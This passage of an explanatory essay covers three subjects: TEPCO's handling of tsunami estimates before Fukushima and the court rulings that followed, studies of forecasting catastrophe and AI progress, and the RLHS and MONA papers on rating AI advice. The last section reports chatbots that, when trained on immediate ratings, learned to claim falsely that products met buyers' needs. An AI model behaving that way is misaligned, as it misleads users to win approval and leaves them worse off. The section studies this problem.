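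The tsunami followed a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan on March 11, 2011. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, give its height at the plant as about 13 meters. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground only 10 meters above the local sea-level mark, and many of the emergency generators were in basements. The plant lost its outside power and 12 of its 13 generators, and without cooling, three reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people left their homes, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

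### From 3.1 meters to 15.7 meters

TEPCO based its original application on a tsunami of 3.122 meters, a height recorded near the plant site after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The ground at the site was about 30 meters high. The company cut it down to 10 meters, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater, and put the reactors closer to bedrock.

The table combines Synolakis and Kânoğlu's figures with findings from the executives' criminal case in the Supreme Court of Japan, *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), and from The Asahi Shimbun's report on a civil case, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*.

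| Date | Event | Tsunami height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | TEPCO applies to build the plant | 3.1 m |
| 2002 onward | TEPCO recalculates with a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| July 2002 | A government research body publishes a long-term earthquake assessment | None given |
| March–April 2008 | A TEPCO affiliate applies the assessment to the plant | Up to 15.7 m |
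| July 2008 | Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, asks the engineering society to study the estimate | – |
| 2009 | TEPCO updates its standard calculation with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| November 2010 | TEPCO presents its tsunami analysis at an international symposium | 5.7 m |
| March 7, 2011 | TEPCO reports the 2008 estimate to the government | Up to 15.7 m |
| March 11, 2011 | The tsunami arrives | About 13 m |

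The low and high estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about where an earthquake can happen. The engineering society's method starts from the largest known tsunami for each stretch of coast and varies the details. It placed no earthquake source along the ocean trench off Fukushima, so an earthquake there was an unlisted scenario. The government's seismologists thought an earthquake like the one in 1896, which caused a tsunami that killed 22,000 people, could strike anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, near Tokyo. They put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20%. In 2008 the affiliate used the engineering society's method to model the 1896 earthquake as if it had happened farther south, off Fukushima.

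The 15.7-meter figure was for the south side of the site. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give only 8.4 to 10.2 meters for the calculation based on the government's assessment, apparently because they use the water level in front of the reactors. They also describe another 2008 calculation, from a different earthquake model, that gave 8.7 to 9.2 meters. TEPCO wanted to look for sediment from old tsunamis before relying on that one. Accounts differ on whether its search found nothing or found deposits north of the plant that TEPCO dismissed. TEPCO had also removed a high cliff from the site. A seismologist on the investigation committee remarked that there was of course no record of great tsunami damage there, because the cliff had stood in that spot.

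### The briefing in June 2008

The Tokyo High Court later found, in a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, that TEPCO's civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining the estimate to Muto on June 10, 2008. They told him that a wall alone would have to be about 10 meters high to keep the water out, on ground already 10 meters above the sea. An offshore breakwater could reduce the wall's height to about 3 meters, but would need permits that nobody had yet looked into.

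The height surprised everyone in the room. Muto asked how the two methods differed, how reliable the estimate was and how the engineers had worked out the probabilities. One engineer admitted that the seismologists had given no clear grounds for their view, but said that it could not be ruled out scientifically. He also expected the experts who would review the plant's safety to insist on it. Muto asked for more details and did not decide whether to build anything. In July he referred the question to the engineering society.

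In 2012, NAIIC, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament to investigate the accident, called the disaster "man-made" and rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen it. It said regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several chances to act, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). The commission traced the root causes to organizations and regulation rather than to any individual's incompetence, as beSpacific's *Report* shows.

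### How much doubt was reasonable

TEPCO's managers mainly doubted the probability of a flood, and they had some good reasons. None of the questions the court lists from the June meeting was about how bad a flood would be. In the oil-spill and extinction surveys, by contrast, people struggled to judge severity.

The 20% figure rested on three earthquakes since 1611, and the seismologists weren't sure that all three belonged in the same group. One committee member had argued in print that an undersea landslide caused the 1611 tsunami, but he didn't raise this in the committee and, by the court's account, went along with the general mood. The Cabinet Office saw the draft in 2002 and would have preferred that it stay unpublished. It doubted that such limited data could justify heavy spending on disaster prevention, and had a warning about the data's limits added to the preface. In 2003 the research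 body graded its own earthquake assessments from A to D. It gave this one an A for the size of the earthquake but a C, "somewhat low", for both its location and its probability.

Experts were split as well. In a 2004 survey, seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that they did not happen off Fukushima. The 0.6 measures confidence in a theory, not the probability of a flood, but a developer who asks experts whether a disaster "could happen" may easily mistake one for the other.

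If one in five of the earthquakes in the government's assessment would strike where they could flood the plant, the chance of a flood within 30 years is 20% × 0.2 = 4%, or 2.4% after allowing for the experts' doubts. An analysis that TEPCO commissioned in 2003 gave a much lower chance, slightly less than 1 in 100,000 per year for a 10-meter tsunami at reactor 4, though the method was still experimental. The last column multiplies each chance by 13.321 trillion yen, a court's later estimate of what the accident cost TEPCO.

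| Basis for the probability | Chance of a flood in 30 years | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Government assessment, fully trusted | 4% | 533 billion yen |
| Government assessment, weighted at 0.6 | 2.4% | 320 billion yen |
| TEPCO's commissioned analysis | Just under 0.03% | About 4 billion yen |

People can agree on the 15.7 meters and the cost of an accident and still disagree by a factor of 80 about how much protection is worth buying. When the remedy is expensive, a manager also has a reason to prefer the lowest figure. The manager would probably not have learned quickly from experience either. Even if the chance of a flood was 2.4% over 30 years, it was only about 0.2% over the 32 months between Muto's decision and the tsunami, so the delay would almost always have looked harmless.

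The seismologist Koketsu (2016), in *Scientific aspects of the Tohoku earthquake and Fukushima nuclear accident*, concluded that every earlier assessment had failed to foresee the 2011 earthquake and its tsunami, and that the accident was scientifically unforeseeable. But he added that the 2008 assessment showed tsunamis higher than the plant for an area next to the reactors. The estimate came close to the right height but assumed a different, smaller earthquake. That makes it less impressive as a prediction, though a height estimate can be useful for designing a seawall even if it assumes the wrong earthquake.

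Another defense is that one alarming estimate is easy to overlook among many. The research body had graded 18 possible earthquakes, and seven got a C or D for probability. The judge who acquitted the executives in 2019 said nobody could run a nuclear plant if operators had to predict and prepare for every possible tsunami. This defense is weaker than the similar argument about the thousands of terrorism warnings before September 11. TEPCO had ordered the estimate itself, for one plant, during a safety review that the regulator had required since 2006. Under the review guidelines, operators were supposed to consider tsunamis that were extremely rare but possible. TEPCO's own engineers had singled out this estimate and recommended acting on it.

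### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa plant, run by the Tohoku Electric Power Company, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and was hit by a tsunami of about the same height. Its planners had started with an estimate much like Fukushima's. In 1968 a company committee interviewed local people and concluded that the highest likely tsunami was about 3 meters. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. Although it didn't know how high either had been at the site, it set the ground level at 14.8 meters.

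Later calculations raised the expected tsunami height to 9.1 meters and then, in 2002, to 13.6 meters, but the plant was already high enough. The earthquake lowered the ground by a meter, which left less than a meter to spare. Seawater got into a basement through a pump conduit, but the main wave did not reach the facilities and the reactors cooled safely.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu attribute this to a better safety culture. That is plausible for 1968, but it doesn't show that Tohoku Electric was better at judging the government's assessment. In 2008, according to the slides Muto saw, Tohoku Electric didn't think it had to plan for the assessment's scenario either, and intended to ask academics about this view. Its safety margin came from a decision made 40 years earlier, when it could gain extra height by choosing where to build, while TEPCO had to consider a 10-meter wall around a working plant.

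The Tokai Daini plant, about 100 km south of Fukushima, narrowly avoided disaster. Workers finished a 6.1-meter wall around its seawater pumps on March 9, 2011. Two days later the water rose to 5.4 meters, and two of the three emergency generators kept working.

### What the courts made of the same estimate

TEPCO's shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, according to Courts of Japan's *損害賠償請求事件* (2022). The judges found that the 2002 assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it. They held that a nuclear operator must prevent a severe accident even if the possibility is remote, and called Muto's decision to wait extremely irrational. They also considered making the main buildings and equipment watertight, which would have been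 cheaper than building a giant wall. TEPCO could have done this in about two years, so if it had started in July 2008, it would have finished roughly eight months before the tsunami.

The criminal case concerned the deaths of 44 people, most of them elderly patients who died during or after evacuation. On March 5, 2025, the Supreme Court let the acquittals of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, stand. The charge required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the executives could have foreseen a tsunami above the 10-meter ground. The court found nothing unreasonable in the lower courts' conclusion that the assessment did not show such a tsunami to be a realistic possibility. The assessment offered little positive support for the disputed part, the research body had given that part a low grade, and government agencies had not fully adopted it.

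The lawyers who brought the prosecution did not argue that TEPCO could have finished a seawall or other defenses in time, so the case depended on whether the executives should have shut the plant down. The lower courts reasoned that a duty to take such a drastic step requires a strong warning. By that reasoning, an estimate too weak to justify a shutdown can still justify a smaller measure, such as watertight doors.

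Up to this point the two outcomes were compatible, since a civil court doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt. On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award under civil law. It asked whether the tsunami was foreseeable enough to oblige the directors to act, weighing the enormous harm of an accident against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it wasn't enough to justify rapid construction work. Newsday (2025) reports that the court found the executives' lack of urgency understandable. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, by CNIC, a group critical of nuclear power, quotes a warning in the ruling that a halt would disrupt supply and raise prices.

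The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that on this reasoning nobody could ever be liable, because earthquake predictions are always uncertain. He has a point, since a court that waits for settled science will excuse inaction on disasters that are too rare to have a good record. The High Court's defenders can answer that a director who had to act on every respectable minority opinion would soon be unable to run a plant. All the judges knew that the tsunami had happened, so hindsight bias may have made the warning look clearer to them than it did in 2008, but most of them still excused the executives.

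### Whether acting would have prevented the accident

The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. The rulings since then have come in lawsuits by evacuees, where a central issue is whether the state should have forced TEPCO to act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court decided, by three votes to one according to JAIF, that the state was not liable. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court went further in one of these cases. It treated foreseeability as irrelevant to the claim based on the 2002 assessment, because the judges were not convinced that a regulator's order would have prevented the accident (Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*).

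This judgment and seven others, covering about 1,900 people in all, became final on January 22, 2026, according to MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026). On September 2, 2026, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen in total but again cleared the state, finding that regulation could hardly have averted the accident. The plaintiffs said they would appeal, according to 张's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026).

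In the 2008 calculation, the water in front of reactors 1 to 4 reached 9.3 meters, just below ground level. A wall built only where the calculation predicted flooding could have protected the ends of the site and left the front open to a 13-meter wave. The protection from watertight rooms would have depended less on where the water came from.

Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the criminal acquittals, but suggested in a separate opinion that TEPCO had failed in another way, by taking more than two years and ten months to report the 2008 estimate to the government. He thought it had a duty to report the estimate promptly. Japanese reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until they met the regulator's requirements. If the government had responded to an early report by ordering better defenses, all the reactors on the low ground might have been shut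 down by March 2011, even with the defenses unfinished. Kusano admitted that the government might not have given that order. But Muto could have sent the estimate to the regulator without believing it or finding the money for a wall.

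## Forecasting catastrophe and AI progress

TEPCO's managers and the government's seismologists disagreed about how likely a large tsunami was, and neither side had a record of past forecasts to show whom to trust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was an attempt to build such a record for much larger disasters. About half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts on short-term questions.

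### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October. Its 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These definitions fixed the severity in advance, so participants had to judge only the probability.

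*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament in which experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online within their own group. In later stages, the two groups argued with each other. Each team summarized the arguments behind its members' forecasts, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

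The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and guessed what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the most accurate guesses earned the highest scores. The organizers also gave prizes for good explanations.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and the score measures how well someone knows other people's opinions, so it rewards people for predicting a mistake that everyone shares. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would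 say. This may be because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

### How far apart the two groups stayed

The table shows median forecasts for 2100, taken from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts in the last two rows are all AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
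| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for persuasive arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result could embarrass them for decades. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This evidence concerns only the worried participants, and the skeptics may have been just as stubborn.

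Some participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Teammates could take more than a week to give feedback, and one participant had forgotten the question by then. Many of the written notes also seemed hasty. Other commenters pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement, so the experts' median may be higher than their fields' median.

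The groups disagreed partly about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked people to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labor. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. The groups also disagreed about what such an AI could do. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places. Others replied that there are many possible methods and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

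A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

The groups disagreed less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when they divided an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Someone deciding only where to spend a little more money may not need to settle the dispute, but an AI system deciding whether a gamble is worth taking needs the probability.

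The probabilities may also depend on how the organizers asked for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who are more used to thinking about probabilities, but even a hundredfold effect would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

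More reassuringly, the superforecasters seem to have left some room for unlisted scenarios, which the students with the pruned fault tree mostly failed to do. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1%, while their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, though medians of separate questions need not add up. Support theory predicts the opposite, that people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts.

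### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
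| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts did better here, but it's hard to say by how much, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four results. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 according to the experts and 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI. If they amount to a single surprise, the experts gave it only about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

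By contrast, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields did not differ reliably in accuracy. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

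Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend. A median cannot remove an error that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve, because it only cancels errors in different directions.

Since then, forecasters have overestimated some things about AI and underestimated others. In a separate survey about 2025, they were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies one clear exception among the benchmarks. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.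 Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, so they misjudged the companies as well as the technology.

### Why a good record doesn't settle the long-term dispute

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, which is the tournament's most important result for judging catastrophes. Accurate forecasters included both the worried and the unworried. A developer who wants probabilities for a disaster that has never happened might reasonably trust the people with the best record on questions that have answers, but in the tournament this would not have favored either group.

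One reason is that people who disagreed about 2100 often agreed about the next few years. The tournament found that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators. Two people who give the same short-term forecasts get the same score, however much they disagree about extinction, so their scores on the 38 questions can't show which of them is right about it.

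The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. It comes from 38 questions and from people who were all fairly accurate, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Questions that resolve in 2030 will provide another test. But even then, the developer would be assuming that skill at forecasting eight years ahead also helps with forecasting unprecedented events.

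Waiting for the catastrophe forecasts themselves to resolve would not help much either. Suppose someone thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right about the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. The experts gave such a catastrophe a 0.35% chance by 2030 and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%. If 2030 arrives without one, the evidence favors the superforecasters by

(1 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0035) ≈ 1.003

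and this person should raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.1%. If there is still no catastrophe by 2100, the ratio is 0.9787 / 0.88, or about 1.11, and their confidence should be only 52.7%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the experts, but it would come after more than 800 million deaths.

### AI and biological risk

Two studies asked people to predict AI abilities that matter for biological weapons, then checked the predictions within months. The first, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk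 and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025, months after the survey.

The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks with little instruction. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks.

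| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The 30 biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists were furthest off even about novices without AI, so they misjudged more than the effect of AI. People with years of laboratory experience may find it hard to imagine how many small mistakes a beginner makes, much as healthy people find it hard to imagine life with an illness.

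The samples of forecasters were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. The trial was also small. The percentages correspond to about four successes with AI and five without, so the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, which is still below the forecasters' median of 27%.

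The two studies show that forecasters can underestimate how soon AI will pass a written test and overestimate how much the same generation of AI will help a beginner in the laboratory, so a developer can't correct such forecasts by raising or lowering them all. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after AI had matched the virologists, and some forecasters may have reacted to that surprise by expecting too much of AI in the next study. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They were expecting slow improvement, as forecasters mistakenly did in the first study.

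### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The first study also asked for conditional forecasts, which estimate the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if AI companies had strong protections against misuse and suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen their customers and orders.

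These forecasts are useful because a government or a company can learn from them what might change the risk. They are also very hard to score. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that favors a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only 1.012. At constant risk, it would take almost 250 years without an epidemic to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. Even one epidemic would favor the higher figure by only 5 to 1, since an epidemic is possible under both.

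Another obstacle is that only one of the two scenarios can happen. AI has matched the virologists, so nobody will observe 2028 in a world where it hasn't. The estimate for that world can't be checked against an outcome, and neither can the difference between the two estimates, which matters most to policymakers.

A forecaster can at least check whether their numbers fit together. If q is the chance that AI reaches the ability in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

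0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

If q is 10%, r is about 0.17%. If q is above 20%, r would have to be negative, so it is inconsistent to hold these two estimates and consider the ability more than 20% likely. Most experts expected the ability after 2030, so the medians are compatible. That doesn't show they are accurate, and the same experts turned out to be wrong about q.

Unusually, the condition in the second study later came true. If the conditional forecast had been a good guide to people's later beliefs, the median should have risen to about 1.5%. Instead, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the same as the earlier baseline, although their definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. They were a different panel and may have thought that new safeguards had lowered the risk. Still, people seem to have reacted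 more strongly to the virology test as a hypothetical than as a fact. That fits the earlier finding that an event seems more likely when a question supplies a cause for it.

The same forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. When 65 of them learned that AI had not helped the novices, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so the agreement isn't good evidence that they became more accurate.

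A conditional forecast can also mislead people about causes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example that someone may correctly predict a bad economy if the Democrats win an American election, because a bad economy helps them win. This doesn't mean that electing them would harm the economy. Similarly, if AI masters virology early, it will probably be better at many other things too. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect all those abilities, so preventing AI from learning virology might lower the risk by less than the forecast suggests.

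### AI systems as forecasters

Developers could also ask an AI system for the probabilities. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by an average of 20.03 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by only 0.26 by summer 2026, a difference far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, trailing by 12.08 points. Taking a median is therefore not enough, because someone also has to know which forecasters to include.

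Results on another benchmark are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

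The market questions also give forecasters a lot of help. According to *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, each forecaster can see the current market price, yet 442 of 527 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A system can therefore do well by mostly copying a crowd of people with money or a reputation at stake. For an unprecedented disaster, a crowd may exist, but nobody knows whether its price is accurate.

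AI forecasters are judged on questions that soon have answers. Metaculus gives as typical examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. A bot can extrapolate from Tesla's past delivery reports, and the next report will soon show whether its forecast was right. An unprecedented catastrophe offers no past cases to extrapolate from and no chance to correct the forecast afterward.

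Adding many questions about rare disasters to the benchmarks would not solve this. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about independent disasters, each with a 0.1% chance of happening. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case a bot that answered "impossible" every time would get a perfect score. Developers who chose bots by their scores would then select the one most wrong about the disasters they care about, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

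AI progress is harder to forecast than Tesla's deliveries, and forecasters have done worse at it. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one in that time.

Tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier had also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. To test forecasts about causes, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, play it on many times with and without a change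 to one decision, and count how often each outcome follows. This lets them check conditional forecasts in a way that real history doesn't allow, though only for disasters that the game's designers programmed into it.

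## Rating advice before or after seeing its consequences: RLHS and MONA

Researchers can reload a game of Freeciv to find out what a decision leads to, but a person who rates an AI system's advice usually has to guess. Such a rating is foresight feedback, because the rater gives it before knowing the consequences. Two papers respond differently to the weakness of this feedback. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to raters before they rate the advice, so that they give hindsight feedback instead. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the feedback based on prediction and preventing outcomes from influencing it.

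### How false hope earns a good rating

Liang and colleagues begin with the user's utility, which measures how things turn out for the user after a conversation with an AI system:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

At each step t, s is the state of the world, a is what the user does, and r is how good the result is by the user's own preferences. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later results count for less.

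Nobody can observe U when the conversation ends, so a rater has to estimate it. There are two ways to do this:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) is the expected utility if the world is in state s and a user in state of mind z acts in it. The possible states come from the user's beliefs, b, for the foresight value and from a world model's predictions, P, for the hindsight value. The world model is a program that simulates what happens next from its own information, w.

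The conversation shapes z, so an AI system can raise the foresight value by making the user believe that the world is better than it is. It can't raise the hindsight value in this way if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The user's beliefs then still affect what the user does, but they no longer affect what consequences the rater expects.

Liang and colleagues set the buyer's utility at 0 for buying nothing and at −1 for buying a product that fails the buyer's requirement. If a buyer needs an 8K television and none of the three models in the shop has that resolution, buying any of them gives −1. When a product meets the requirement, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 when another 8K television costs $1,438 gives 0.77.

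The table compares a false answer with an honest one, on the assumption that the false answer makes the buyer 90% sure that television A is the cheapest one with 8K.

| | Chatbot claims that A has 8K | Chatbot admits that none has 8K |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer does | Buys A | Buys nothing |
| Foresight value | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0 |
| Actual utility | −1 | 0 |

Ratings based on the foresight value are higher for the false answer, even though it leaves the buyer worse off. Training reinforces whatever raters score highly, so the chatbot can learn to give false answers without having a goal of deceiving anyone. This is Goodhart's law with the buyer's expectations as the measure. The buyer's mistake differs from those in affective forecasting, where people know what will happen to them but misjudge how they will feel about it.

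### Results in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot had a description of three options, while the customer saw only their prices, or not even those. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two competing businesses, made choices and said which service they preferred. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 preferences for training and 1,000 for validation. With RLHS, the customer learned the simulated outcome, such as whether the new television really had 8K, before stating a preference.

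After ordinary training on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, but after RLHS it said that none of the televisions had it. The table shows this model's averages in the shopping task, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
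| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During ordinary training, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. Only a failed purchase has negative utility, and it is never below −1, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that failed their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing.

The −0.71 came from training with PPO, in which the chatbot keeps generating new answers for a reward model to score. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferences without a separate reward model, utility fell only to −0.51. The difference is probably because a chatbot that keeps generating new answers has more chances to find ones that raters overrate.

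*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how such training changes a chatbot's claims. When Llama-3-8B had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate feedback and in 67.9% afterward. When its information didn't specify the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that its claims had become much less closely tied to the truth, though the model had mostly not become confused about it.

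True but misleading statements also became more harmful. On average, each one lowered the customer's utility by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterward. A rater who checks only for false statements would miss them.

### Whether people respond as the simulated customers did

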